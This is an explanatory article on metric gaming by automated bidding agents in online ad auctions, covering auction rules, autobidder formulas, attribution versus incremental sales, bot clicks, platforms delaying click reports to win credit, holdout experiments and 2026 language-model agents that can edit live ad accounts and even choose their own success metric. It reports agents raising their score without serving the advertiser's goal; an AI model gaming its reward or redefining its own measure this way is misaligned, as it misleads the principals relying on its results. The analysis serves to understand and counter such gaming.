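# Metric gaming by bidding agents in automated auctions and advertising markets

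## Automated auctions, bidding agents and what counts as gaming a metric

Metric gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal the score stands for. People and firms do it as well as software, but automated auctions make it unusually easy to study. When a web page or an app opens, a platform offers the ad space to advertisers, collects their bids and picks a winner before the page finishes loading. No person can bid that fast, so advertisers use software agents and give each one a number to maximise, such as clicks, reported sales or profit. Firms in power and financial markets increasingly do the same. Judging whether an agent is doing its job or only raising its number requires knowing how the auction sets prices, how the agent arrives at a bid, and whose goal the number stands for.

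### How the auctions set prices

Suppose two advertisers bid for one ad space, one offering $10 and the other $6. In a second-price auction the $10 bidder wins and pays $6, the runner-up's bid. In a first-price auction the same bidder wins and pays $10. The seller may also set a reserve price, a minimum for the sale. A reserve of $7 rules out the $6 bid and makes the second-price winner pay $7, while the first-price winner still pays $10. A reserve of $11 leaves the space unsold under both rules. (Under a "soft" reserve, a bid below the minimum can still win, but then pays its full amount.)

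Search engines sell several ad spaces on a page at once, usually through a generalised second-price auction, which ranks the bids and charges each winner the next bid down. If three advertisers bid $10, $6 and $2 per click for two spaces, the $10 bidder takes the top space and pays $6 per click, and the $6 bidder takes the lower one and pays $2. Real platforms also weight each bid by how likely people are to click on the ad.

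These rules differ in whether advertisers do best by bidding what the space is worth to them. Economists call an auction truthful if they do. A second-price auction for a single space is truthful because a bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not the price the winner pays. An advertiser who values the space at $10 therefore cannot do better than bid $10. A first-price auction is not truthful, because against a rival bid of $6 the same advertiser could win with $6.01 and keep $3.99. The generalised second-price auction is not truthful either. If a click is worth $10 to the top bidder, and the top space draws 100 clicks while the lower one draws 80, bidding $10 wins 100 clicks at $6 each, for a gain of $400. Bidding $5 wins the lower space and its 80 clicks at $2 each, for a gain of $640.

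Much of the display-ad market has moved from second-price to first-price auctions. According to *Explaining algorithmic* (2026) by Luis Rijo, who runs the trade site PPC Land, several exchanges began testing first-price auctions in September 2017, and Google completed its switch on 10 September 2019. In addition to the model that values each ad, buyers then needed a second model for "bid shading", which predicts the lowest price that would still win.

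### How an autobidder turns a goal into a bid

An autobidder is a software agent that sets the bid in each auction for an advertiser, who supplies only a goal and limits. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the main products. The oldest takes a daily budget and a list of keywords and buys as many clicks as it can. A target CPA is a limit on the average cost per acquisition (a sale or sign-up). A target ROAS is a minimum average return on ad spend, so a target of 4 means at least $4 of sales per dollar of advertising. The autobidder may belong to the platform that runs the auction or to a third party.

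The agent first predicts what an ad is worth. According to Rijo, Google's version estimates the chance of a sale from more than 20 signals at the moment of the auction, including the device, location and search query. The agent then multiplies its estimated values by a single factor, called the bid multiplier, to produce its bids.

With a target CPA of $50 and a 10% chance of a sale, the obvious bid is 0.1 × $50 = $5. In a second-price auction that is often too low for the goal. Suppose two such ads come up, and rivals' bids put their prices at $3 and $7. A $5 bid wins only the cheaper one, which costs $3 for an expected 0.1 sales, or $30 per sale. A bid slightly above $7 wins both: $10 for 0.2 expected sales, an average of exactly $50. The agent therefore raises its multiplier from 50 to just over 70. Aggarwal and colleagues derive the general rule. In a truthful auction, with a target cost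 per sale T and no budget in the way, the best bid is

(T + 1/α) × predicted sales,

where α is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of slack in the target would buy. Here 1/α is $20. A budget that runs short lowers the multiplier.

An agent that pays at a rate of $70 per sale to reach a $50 average is a value maximiser. It maximises value within its limits and does not count leftover money as a gain. A utility maximiser maximises value minus payment. If a sale is worth $50 to the advertiser, a utility maximiser buys the $3 ad, gains $2 and does not buy the other ad.

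Both kinds of agent have to find the multiplier without knowing future prices. For a utility maximiser with only a budget to respect, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple feedback rule from Balseiro and Gur (2019). The agent divides each value by 1 + α, with α starting at zero (this α measures how tight the budget is). After each auction it updates

α ← max(α + η × (payment − budget per auction), 0),

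where η is a small step size. The survey prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would make an overspending agent bid more. With $100 for 100 auctions and η = 0.1, an ad worth $3 draws a bid of $3. If the agent pays $2 for it, that is $1 above the average it can afford, α rises to 0.1, and the next $3 ad draws a bid of $2.73. If that bid loses, α falls back to zero.

In first-price auctions a constant multiplier is no longer best, since the bid is also the price. Designers often use reinforcement learning for these auctions, and for markets whose rules nobody has written into the agent. A simple learner keeps an estimated reward for each bid it could make. It usually chooses the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and moves that bid's estimate part of the way towards the reward it receives. If the estimate for a $6.50 bid is 2.0, the agent receives a reward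 of 3.5 and it moves the estimate a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 2.15. The procedure is the same whatever the reward represents.

Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned with the best alternative bidding rule in hindsight. Under the feedback rule above, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so the average regret per auction shrinks towards zero. Earnings here are measured by the same score that the agent maximises, so low regret is evidence that the agent optimises the score well, but little evidence about whether the score was worth optimising.

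### What metric gaming is

A principal (the person or firm an agent works for) wants to achieve a goal G. G is slow or expensive to observe, so the principal scores the agent on a metric M instead. The agent games the metric when it takes an action that raises M but not G, compared with what it would otherwise have done.

Gaming in this sense does not require intent, and the learner in the last example has none. Disappointing performance alone is not gaming. An action that raises M by ten and G by one may be poor value, but it still raises G.

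M and G can diverge because of how the platform measures results. A platform typically reports attributed conversions, the sales that a reporting rule credits to an ad, whereas the advertiser gains only from incremental conversions, which would not have happened without the ad. M and G can also diverge because of the limits set for the agent. The value maximiser above doubled its expected sales and stayed on target, but if a sale is worth $50, the advertiser's expected profit fell from $2 to zero. This was gaming if the advertiser wanted profit, since the agent raised M at the expense of G, but not if the advertiser wanted as many sales as possible at an average cost of $50. Finally, M and G can diverge because today's bids affect prices and rivals' later bids. An agent can then improve its score by weakening competition, without choosing its ads any better.

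The general idea is older than online advertising. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a remark on monetary policy that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: selecting for a high M also selects for errors in M. An autobidder that buys the ads with the highest predicted sale rates ends up with many whose rates the model overestimated.
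- Extremal: a very high M lies in conditions where the old link to G no longer holds. The response of people who have seen an ad twice is a poor guide to people who have seen it forty times.
- Causal: acting on M changes or bypasses whatever connected it to G. People who search for a brand by name often buy with or without an ad, so an agent that buys those searches collects credit for sales it did not cause.
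- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the metric. A site owner who earns money per click runs bots that click.

Metric gaming by a bidding agent comes closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, a subtype of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The name refers to a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In this subtype, the principal rewards a metric, and the agent acts on a cause of that metric that the principal overlooked.

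The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, but it need not amount to gaming. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric M as the goal G plus an error, and calculate how expected G changes as one selects for higher M. If G and the error are independent, both follow a bell curve, and G has twice the variance of the error, each extra unit of M raises expected G by two thirds of a unit. They call this case "benign" because selecting for higher M still increases G, even though M becomes a worse guide at the top of the range. If the error instead has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve, the highest scores come mainly from error. G may then stall, which they call the weak case. In the strong case, an example constructed so that large errors accompany low values of G, expected G falls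 to its minimum.

Raw click counts are probably heavy-tailed, since a single bot network can produce more clicks in an hour than any fluctuation in genuine traffic would. This is a guess, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say the tails of real metrics still need to be measured.

### Three hard cases

Two advertisers might compete in a first-price auction for ad space that is worth $10 to one and $6 to the other. The $10 advertiser scores its bidding agent on profit, and the agent bids $6.01 instead of $10.

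Suppose an advertiser gives a bidding agent $100 and scores it on clicks. The agent could buy 50 clicks from people at $2 each, which would produce one sale. Instead, it finds a site selling clicks at 50 cents and buys 200, all from bots.

In a final example with the same $10 and $6 advertisers, competition would let the $10 advertiser win at about $6. But over many rounds both agents settle on bidding $1, and the auction breaks the tie by a coin toss.

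| Action | Advertisers' goal | Seller's goal | Market's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading a bid from $10 to $6.01 | Profit rises from $0 to $3.99 | Revenue falls from $10 to $6.01 | Unchanged; the space goes where it is worth $10 |
| Buying bot clicks | The one sale disappears | $100 still comes in, but to the bot site | Falls; no person sees the ads |
| Both agents bidding $1 | Profits rise from $4 and $0 to $4.50 and $2.50 | Revenue falls from $6 to $1 | Average value of the space to its winner falls from $10 to $8 |

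The shaded bid is ordinary strategy, because M and G are both the advertiser's profit and the bid raises both. The seller would have preferred $10, but the agent works for the advertiser, and a first-price rule gives bidders a reason to shade. The seller still gets about as much as a second-price auction would have brought.

Bot clicks count as gaming by the advertiser's own standard, because M quadruples while sales drop to zero. This is true even if the agent cannot tell a bot from a person. Rijo reports in *The week AI agents got the ad account* (2026) that 75.6% of marketers say they lose ad budget to bots, while 5.3% operate a dedicated platform for detecting invalid traffic. He also reports that automated requests made up 57.5% of all web traffic in June 2026, but that figure covers every kind of automated request and does not directly measure the share of ad clicks that come from bots.

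The $1 bids are harder to classify. They are an example of bid suppression, which means bids staying below the competitive level for any reason. Both advertisers got what they wanted, since each agent raised its advertiser's profit. But the seller loses $5 a round, and the market loses value because half the time the space now goes to the advertiser who values it less. A platform or a regulator lets agents pursue profit because it expects competition to give each space to whoever values it most. Judged by that goal, the $1 bids meet the definition of gaming, because the agents' combined profit, which is their score, rose from $4 to $7 while the value they produced fell from $10 to $8.

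So an agent can game against one party with the same bids that loyally serve another. Anyone who accuses an agent of gaming should say whose G they mean, especially when the company that runs the auction also supplies the agent.

### How much bidding is automatic

The most widely circulated figure is that autobidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, present it as a recent estimate and cite a 2024 paper. But *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) gives the same figure with a source from 2020, so the figure is at least six years old. Google says on an undated page, *Demystifying automation*, that over 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. That is a share of advertisers, not of traffic, and an advertiser may automate one campaign and run the rest by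 hand.

Newer evidence is patchy, but it points to more automation. Meta (2025) told investors that its fully automated ad tools were handling more than $60 billion of spending a year, based on the current rate. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries, in which use of third-party AI bidding rose from 42% to 50% in a year. The survey comes from DoubleVerify, a vendor with an interest in the result. The same marketers reported that the time they spent on manual optimisation had fallen by only 14 minutes a week.

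Platforms are also withdrawing manual controls. Since 1 October 2026, Microsoft has not let advertisers set a maximum price per click for new campaigns that use its standalone "maximise" strategies. Older campaigns and several other strategies keep the option, according to Search Engine Land. In August 2026, OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new ad groups in ChatGPT. Rijo reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the strategy does not guarantee a particular cost per sale or return.

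The larger change of 2026 was that general-purpose AI agents, built on language models, gained permission to alter live ad accounts. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model find and operate outside software. The agent creates the campaign and sets its budget and target. An autobidder usually places the bids in each auction, which has to finish within about a tenth of a second.

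Meta opened its ads MCP server to any developer on 16 July 2026. Its uses include creating, editing and deleting campaigns, and account owners can set rules to keep an agent away from budgets (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). New campaigns start paused, and the AI application asks for confirmation before activating them (Meta, *Ad creation and management*). X followed on 24 August with 23 tools, ten of which can make changes to live accounts, according to PPC Land. At Amazon, an agent can now build a whole product campaign from one prompt, and Amazon Ads describes the campaign as ready to launch after review and approval.

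Google has been more cautious. Its server gained its first write tools on 2 November, for ad assets and labels, but still cannot change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords. *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new tools are on by default, although Google's guide still described the server as read-only as of 9 November. Other companies sell access across platforms. *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform* (Rijo, 2026) describes a chat tool that can change campaigns on seven platforms, subject to budget caps.

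In *Explaining agentic AI*, published at the end of August 2026, Rijo judges that nearly every advertising deployment so far either recommends an action or waits for approval before taking it. The approval step is firmer on some platforms than on others. X creates every campaign paused, but the agent's own tools, which had grown to 74 by October, include the command that activates it. Those tools also let an agent change M itself, by creating the tracking tags that record sales on an advertiser's website and choosing which tag a campaign treats as its primary measure of success.

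## Choosing the result the agent is rewarded for

Bidding agents are usually rewarded for attributed conversions. Under last-touch attribution, the industry's standard rule, the last ad that reached the buyer before the sale gets all the credit. The last-click version counts only ads the buyer clicked. A sale counts the same whether or not the buyer would have bought without the ad, so an agent that maximises the count doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

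### Buying people who would have bought anyway

An agent that scores points for attributed conversions does best by valuing an ad at

value of a sale × P(sale with ad).

If only incremental conversions count, the right figure is

value of a sale × [P(sale with ad) − P(sale without ad)].

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) calls the first rule value-based bidding and the second lift-based bidding. "Value" should mean profit in both rules. *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution* (Lewis and Wong, 2018) multiplies the price of a sale by the gross margin, so a $125 order at a 40% margin is worth $50.

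Take a shop for which a sale is worth $50 and an ad impression costs $0.80. Its returning shoppers buy 10% of the time without the ad and 11% of the time with it. New visitors buy 1% of the time without the ad and 3% with it. The first rule produces bids of $5.50 for a returning shopper and $1.50 for a new visitor, so the agent buys both. The second produces bids of $0.50 and $1.00, so the agent buys only the new visitors. Here is what $800, or 1,000 impressions, achieves in each group:

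| | Returning shoppers | New visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed sales | 110 | 30 |
| Cost per attributed sale | $7.27 | $26.67 |
| Incremental sales | 10 | 20 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $80 | $40 |
| Profit from the ads | −$300 | +$200 |

The attribution report ranks the groups in the wrong order. Returning shoppers look almost four times cheaper than new visitors, but an extra sale to a returning shopper costs twice as much as one to a new visitor and loses the shop $30.

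The agent can learn to prefer returning shoppers without being programmed to. A simple learner that tries both groups gets 0.11 sales per ad from returning shoppers and 0.03 from new visitors, so it shifts its spending toward returning shoppers. This can happen even if its predictions are perfectly accurate. A more accurate model may do more harm, because the people most likely to buy are often already about to check out. Moving $800 from new visitors to returning shoppers raises the score by 80 sales but cuts the shop's real gain by 10, which is metric gaming by the definition in the previous section. A stricter target CPA does not help, because the agent gives up the new visitors first.

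### What happened when firms withheld the ads

The best-known evidence comes from eBay, which used algorithms to manage more than 100 million search keywords. In March 2012 the company stopped advertising on searches containing its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2013) found that free search results picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks. Most of the 5.6% loss seen in a before-and-after comparison was seasonal, and it disappeared when the study used traffic from Google, where eBay had kept its ads running, as a control.

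In a 60-day test, eBay switched off all its ads on searches that did not include its brand name for a random 30% of its US traffic. The effect on sales was too small to distinguish from zero. The ads attracted new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. More frequent buyers did not respond but accounted for most of the ad spending, so the average return was negative. eBay's average probably does not apply to a little-known shop, which would waste less on ads to loyal customers because it has fewer of them.

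Xu and colleagues tested the two bidding rules at Yahoo. They split users at random into three equal groups. The first saw no ads from the bidders under test, the second saw ads from a value-based bidder, and the third saw ads from a lift-based bidder. Five advertisers took part for a week, and the researchers counted sales and other desired actions over three weeks. For the first advertiser, the three groups produced 642, 714 and 826 actions respectively, so the value-based bidder caused 72 extra actions and the lift-based bidder caused 184. Across the five advertisers, the lift-based bidder caused 1.8 to 4.7 times as many extra actions as the value-based bidder.

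The smallest of these gains could easily be luck. It is a gap of 32 actions (1,509 against 1,477), and chance alone typically produces a gap of about 55 between two counts of that size. The gaps for the fourth and fifth advertisers are far too large for chance to explain.

Both bidders got credit for the same number of actions in each campaign (50 in the first and 80 in the second, for example) because the advertisers paid a fixed price per attributed action and gave both bidders the same budget. Yahoo was acting as a demand-side platform (DSP), a firm that bids on advertisers' behalf, and the lift-based impressions cost it between 1% and 38% more. It would therefore have earned less by using the rule that served its customers better.

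Xu and colleagues give an example in which the DSP loses money by showing an ad to the user it influences more. An advertiser pays the DSP $100 per attributed sale, and an impression costs $3.50 for either of two users. The first user buys with probability 4% with the ad and 3% without it, and the second with probability 2% with the ad and 0.1% without it. Showing the ad to the first user brings the DSP $4 in expected fees, for a profit of 50 cents. Showing it to the second brings $2, for a loss of $1.50, although the advertiser can then expect 0.05 sales from the pair instead of 0.041. An advertiser who pays an outside firm by attributed sales therefore gives the firm, as well as its software, a reason to favor likely buyers over users the ad influences more.

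The most recent numbers come from TikTok's campaigns to win new users. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared attributed new users with the results of 18 rounds of randomised experiments in up to eight markets. They published eight comparisons, from two markets, in which attribution overstated the number of new users the ads brought in by 179% to 334%. At the low end, 279 users were credited for every 100 the ads brought in, so 64% of the credited users would have come anyway. At the high end, 77% would have. The company keeps its overall average confidential, but the paper describes the unpublished results as following the same pattern.

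### When attribution gives too little credit

Attributed sales can be too low as well as too high. In the Yahoo test, the lift-based bidder got credit for 500 actions in the fifth advertiser's campaign but caused 2,681.

Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, models one way this can happen. Someone sees a product in a video app, does not trust the app's own shop, and buys the product from a large online marketplace. The marketplace does not report the sale back, so the ad that caused it gets no credit. If a share τ of the ad's buyers go elsewhere, and tracking traces a share φ of those purchases back to the ad, attribution records a fraction

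κ = 1 − τ(1 − φ)

of the sales the ad caused. With τ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1, κ is 0.37. In a simulation with those values, the ad caused 15 sales per 1,000 people and attribution recorded 5.5. A randomised experiment that counted purchases everywhere gave 15.4, with a margin of 1.0. A marketing-mix model, which estimates each channel's effect from total sales and spending, gave 9.7 because it credited part of the effect to the marketplace's own ads.

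The error grows when the advertiser uses the measured return to set its budget. Suppose demand rises with the square root of spending, as in Konitzer's simulation, and the advertiser keeps spending until the measured return on the next dollar falls to a fixed minimum. It then spends only κ² times the right amount, or about 14% of it. Konitzer also simulates a case where more persuasive ads attract warier buyers. In that case, the video app's ad revenue peaks when its ads are about 1.7 times as effective as at the start, and is nearly half below that peak when they are 2.6 times as effective.

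These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, which deploys the kind of experiment the paper recommends. They show how large the error could get, but not how common it is. PPC Land cites a claim by Measured, another measurement firm with a commercial interest, that platform reports can understate the incremental value of YouTube and Google's Demand Gen ads by as much as four times. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and together with the eBay result it suggests that an agent maximising attributed sales will move money from ads that first create interest, which tend to get too little credit, to ads close to the purchase, which tend to get too much.

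### Results that other parties can falsify

In the cases so far, the records were accurate and only the credit was misplaced, but advertisers often rely on records from the companies competing for the credit. Measurement firms used to log each click before forwarding the user to the advertiser's page. Newer systems send the user straight to the page and report the click separately, which is faster and better for privacy. When the sale happens in an app store or on a marketplace, the advertiser may have only the platform's report of when the click happened.

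*Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyses what platforms can do with that freedom. Suppose a person clicks an ad on platform A at 10:40, clicks another on platform B at 10:50, and buys at 11:00. B should get the last-click credit. If A reports its click 15 minutes late, at 10:55, A gets the credit instead. If A waits 25 minutes, the report arrives after the sale and earns nothing. Neither platform knows when the purchase will come, so each picks the delay that wins the credit most often. With two identical platforms, the share of credit that goes to the right one can be as low as 34%, which is worse than assigning it at random. If the platforms' click times follow different patterns, the figure can fall close to zero. An agent that divides a budget between platforms by last-click results will send more money to whichever one times its delays best.

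As a remedy, An and colleagues propose the peer-validated mechanism, which bases each platform's credit on the other platforms' reports. The platform's own report only has to arrive before the sale. The advertiser first estimates how likely each platform is to have had the last click. Platform A then gets credit if its rivals' latest report is earlier than a cut-off, which the advertiser sets so that A gets credit exactly as often as it really has the last click.

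With two identical platforms, each is last half the time, so the cut-off is the median click time. If the cut-off is 15 minutes before the sale, the 10:40 and 10:50 clicks give the correct result. B gets credit because A's click came before the cut-off, and A gets none because B's click came after it. A gains nothing by delaying. When both clicks come before the cut-off, both platforms get full credit, and when both come after it, neither does. The total still averages one credit per sale. The platform that was actually last gets credit 75% of the time, but this figure doesn't penalize double payments.

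In simulations with click-time patterns from four real platforms, the mechanism improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points with two identical platforms, but by 30 points with five. The mechanism also needs a reliable estimate of those patterns. A platform might distort the history used for that estimate, and An and colleagues leave this to future work. Even if the mechanism works, it gives the advertiser an accurate record of last clicks, and an agent that maximises last clicks will still prefer the returning shoppers.

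Fabricated results are a harder problem. In click spamming, a platform reports the same click repeatedly so that one report comes just before the sale. The peer-validated mechanism can handle this by counting only the first report. The mechanism was not designed for click injection, in which a platform reports a click that never happened.

Leads, such as completed enquiry forms, are as easy to fake as the clicks in the previous section, and fake leads mislead an agent in the same way. Suppose an insurer scores its agent on completed forms. If $1,000 of advertising yields 50 forms and five customers on a genuine site, but 250 forms and no customers on a site full of bots, the agent will choose the site full of bots.

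Bot traffic is cheap because rivals who count paid policies have stopped bidding for it, so it goes to whichever agent has the poorest measure of success. If that agent also retrains its prediction model on completed forms, the model will score bot-like visitors as excellent prospects, and the agent will bid more for them elsewhere.

One defence is to reward the agent for a result that costs money to fake, such as a paid order that isn't refunded. But the insurer's agent then has five results to learn from instead of 50, and they arrive later. A compromise is to keep counting forms but weight each site's forms by the share of people submitting them who later became customers. That requires the sales department to send its results to the agent, and a new site has no history to base a weight on.

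### Holdout experiments and what they cost

A holdout experiment withholds the ads from a random group of people and compares their purchases with everyone else's. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* defines incremental conversions as the difference between the two groups, and gives the example of a $10,000 campaign with 800 incremental conversions, which cost $12.50 each. The assignment has to be random because the bidding agent has already chosen to show ads to likely buyers. Statistical corrections do not reliably adjust for that choice. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of almost 2,000 Meta campaigns in which sophisticated models without experimental data misjudged the ads' effects by 488% to 948%.

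The simplest holdout compares everyone assigned to each group, including people who would never have seen the ad. If only half of the group eligible for the ad sees it, the measured effect is half the effect on those who see it. Showing the holdout group a charity's ad lets the researcher compare people who saw the real ad with people who would have seen it, but somebody has to pay for the charity's impressions. With "ghost ads", the platform runs the auction as usual for the holdout group, records when the ad would have appeared and shows something else, which allows the same comparison at no media cost. A firm that cannot track individuals can switch ads off in randomly chosen regions. All these methods assume that the groups do not affect each other, which is doubtful when they share a budget or an auction.

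The main cost is sample size. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the purchase rates without and with the ad. The shop from the earlier example would need about 770 new visitors per group, but about 14,750 returning shoppers, whose response is smaller and whose ordinary purchases add more noise. Because the effect enters as a square, an effect half as large needs about four times as many people. An ad that raised purchases from 10% to 10.1% would need 1.4 million per group.

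A bidding decision also depends on whether a detected effect is large enough to cover the ad's cost. The ad has to raise the purchase rate by 1.6 percentage points to break even, since $0.80 is 1.6% of $50. Distinguishing the returning shoppers' one-point increase from a 1.6-point increase takes about 41,000 people per group.

A live test at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent had a large sample, but the effect was too small to measure reliably. Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022) divided users into five groups of about 267,000 and counted visits to a department store chain for a week. Their paper, *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, reports that three lift-based bidders raised visits by 4.1 to 4.8 times as much as the company's standard bidder. The standard bidder's group made 0.4% more visits than the group without ads, and the lift-based groups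 made 1.5% to 1.8% more. But each group's figure has a standard error of about 1.6%. No group reliably differs from any other, so the ratio of 4.8 compares two numbers that could both be zero. The result is consistent with lift-based bidding working well, but it is weak evidence that it does.

Holding people out also means giving up the sales that the ads would have caused. Each ad shown to a new visitor earns the shop 20 cents after costs, so withholding it from 770 people loses only $154. Holding out returning shoppers saves money, but showing ads to the 41,000 in the other group loses about $12,300. A shop that already runs these ads is losing that money anyway.

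According to PPC Land, Google's user-level studies require at least $5,000 of spending, 150 conversions in the group that can see the ads and 65 in the holdout. Google recommends running them for at least 14 days, because shorter studies of products with slow sales measured up to 17% less lift. Most advertisers run one or two studies a year. The trade body IAB and its European counterpart put incrementality figures that platforms report themselves in their weakest category of evidence, because these figures rely on the platform's own attribution rather than an independent control group.

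Random assignment does not remove fake leads. Bots that fill in a form after clicking an ad appear only in the group that gets the ads, so the experiment counts every fake form as incremental. The measured outcome has to be something bots do not produce, such as payments.

### Turning an experiment into a daily reward

Two experiments a year are too few to guide an agent that bids all day. The usual solution is to keep counting attributed sales but multiply them by a correction factor from the experiments. If last-touch attribution reports 1,000 sales and an experiment finds 900 incremental sales, the factor is 0.9.

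A single factor for the whole campaign can make things worse. In the shop example, a campaign that reaches 1,000 people in each group has 140 attributed and 30 incremental sales, so the factor is 0.214. The total is now right. But the factor shrinks every bid in the same proportion, and the bids for new visitors fall below the $0.80 price first:

| What the agent's reward counts | Bid for a returning shopper | Bid for a new visitor | What it buys | Profit |
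|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed sales | $5.50 | $1.50 | Both groups | −$100 |
| Attributed sales × 0.214 | $1.18 | $0.32 | Returning shoppers | −$300 |
| Attributed sales × a factor for each group | $0.50 | $1.00 | New visitors | +$200 |

The factors in the last row, 1/11 for returning shoppers and 2/3 for new visitors, are the share of each group's attributed sales that the ads caused. Xu and colleagues prove that a DSP paid per attributed sale will adopt lift-based bidding only if its credit is proportional to this share. The correction therefore has to be as fine-grained as the agent's choices, but experiments give precise estimates only for large groups.

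Amazon's attribution system tries to bridge this gap with a database of hundreds of thousands of randomised experiments, described by Lewis and colleagues. Amazon trains a model to predict the experiments' results from different attribution methods' estimates for the same campaigns, then applies the learned weights to individual ads. For instance, a shopper sees a brand ad, then a product ad, and buys. Last-touch attribution gives the product ad all the credit, while a machine-learning model gives 0.3 to the brand ad and 0.7 to the product ad. If the learned weights are 0.6 for last-touch and 0.4 for the machine-learning model, the brand ad gets 0.12 of the credit and the product ad gets 0.88. Amazon trains its ad-optimising models on these credits, so the experiments influence what the models learn to buy.

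Some evidence suggests that this kind of prediction works. Konitzer reports the results of an earlier method, Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation, on 2,226 experiments at Meta. For campaigns outside its training data, the method explained 88% of the variation in measured effects, compared with 19% for last-click counts over seven days. Amazon's paper extends that method but illustrates it with invented numbers and gives no accuracy figures. Advertisers also see the credits as shares that add up to 100%, which can help them choose between ads but not judge whether the ads as a whole were worth buying.

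Li and colleagues had far fewer experiments at TikTok, so they trained a model on the days those experiments covered and used it to predict incremental users on other days. The model's inputs are the calendar, the intensity of advertising and signals that track how many users would have come without advertising. The correction for each channel is the prediction divided by the attributed total. When they used earlier experiments to predict later ones, the error was 91% smaller than with raw attribution, and in the eight comparisons the paper reports, the predictions were between 7% too low and 10% too high. After TikTok began to use the figures for budgeting, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Some of that fall may have other causes, because this is a before-and-after comparison, the kind that misled eBay at first.

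Below the channel level, the TikTok system divides the correction among campaigns according to a score, and the paper states that the results are not separate measurements of each campaign's effect. People can allow for this when they set budgets, but an agent that moves money between campaigns to raise its corrected total cannot, and it may end up exploiting errors in the score. The model's signals are another possible weak point. Li and colleagues choose signals that do not react mechanically to changes in campaigns, but if an agent's bids could move them, the agent could raise its reward without bringing in any extra users.

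Any correction also goes out of date as the agent responds to it. An agent that learns to favour new visitors will run out of the most persuadable ones and start bidding for less persuadable ones, for whom 2/3 is too generous. Somebody then has to run the experiment again.

### Bidding on incremental value

The most direct remedy is to have the agent estimate the incremental value of each impression and bid that amount. *HOB* (2025), a paper on automated bidding, lists this as a current line of work in the field. Lewis and Wong point out that the rule doesn't depend on baseline sales. A campaign that causes 1,000 extra sales is worth the same whether the shop would otherwise have sold 1,000 items or 10,000.

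An ad's effect is hard to separate from the baseline because each person either sees the ad or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes. Xu and colleagues train one model on the whole population and run it twice for each person, once with the ad added to that person's history and once without. The training data, however, come from earlier campaigns that targeted likely buyers. To counter this, Moriwaki and colleagues give more weight to people who saw an unusual number of ads compared with similar people. This works only if the data include everything that influenced who saw the ads.

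Random bidding is safer. The agent skips a random share of the auctions it would normally enter, and the analyst compares sales after the auctions it entered with sales after those it skipped. If the agent wins half of the auctions it enters, and the purchase rate is 0.5 percentage points higher after those auctions, each ad shown raises the purchase rate by one point on average. Lewis and Wong build their system around this idea. The agent misses some good impressions this way, and the estimates are noisy, so they suggest keeping the ordinary prediction model except where the experimental results contradict it. A firm that already keeps holdout groups may not need new ones. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes a working system for recommendations, rather than ad auctions, that learned from existing holdouts and needed fewer impressions for the same effect.

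Noise matters more here than in ordinary bidding because the agent subtracts one estimate from another. Suppose its model typically misses each purchase probability by a tenth of its value, with independent errors. The error in the difference is then about 0.3 percentage points on a true effect of 2 points for a new visitor, and about 1.5 points on a true effect of 1 point for a returning shopper. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of returning shoppers will appear to clear the 1.6-point hurdle, and the agent will buy them at a loss. Even with the right reward, the agent still buys some of the same people, now because it selects for errors in its own estimates.

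Advertisers also have to find someone willing to bid on incremental value. A DSP that charges per click or per attributed sale loses income by doing so, and billing for incremental sales would require it and the advertiser to agree on an estimate, since neither can observe which sales the ads caused. As a compromise, CyberAgent's system multiplies the predicted lift by the predicted chance of a click, so the company still collects its fee per click. Since June 2025, Meta has offered campaigns worldwide that optimise for incremental conversions. It reports that these conversions rose by an average of 46% in its own tests.

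Sales also lag behind ads. If the average gap between ad and purchase is a week, and the chance of buying fades steadily after the ad, only 13% of the sales an ad will cause happen within a day, and 63% within a week. An agent that updates its estimates every night will undervalue ads that work slowly, unless it allows for sales still to come. It will also have placed thousands of bids before it can discover a mistake.

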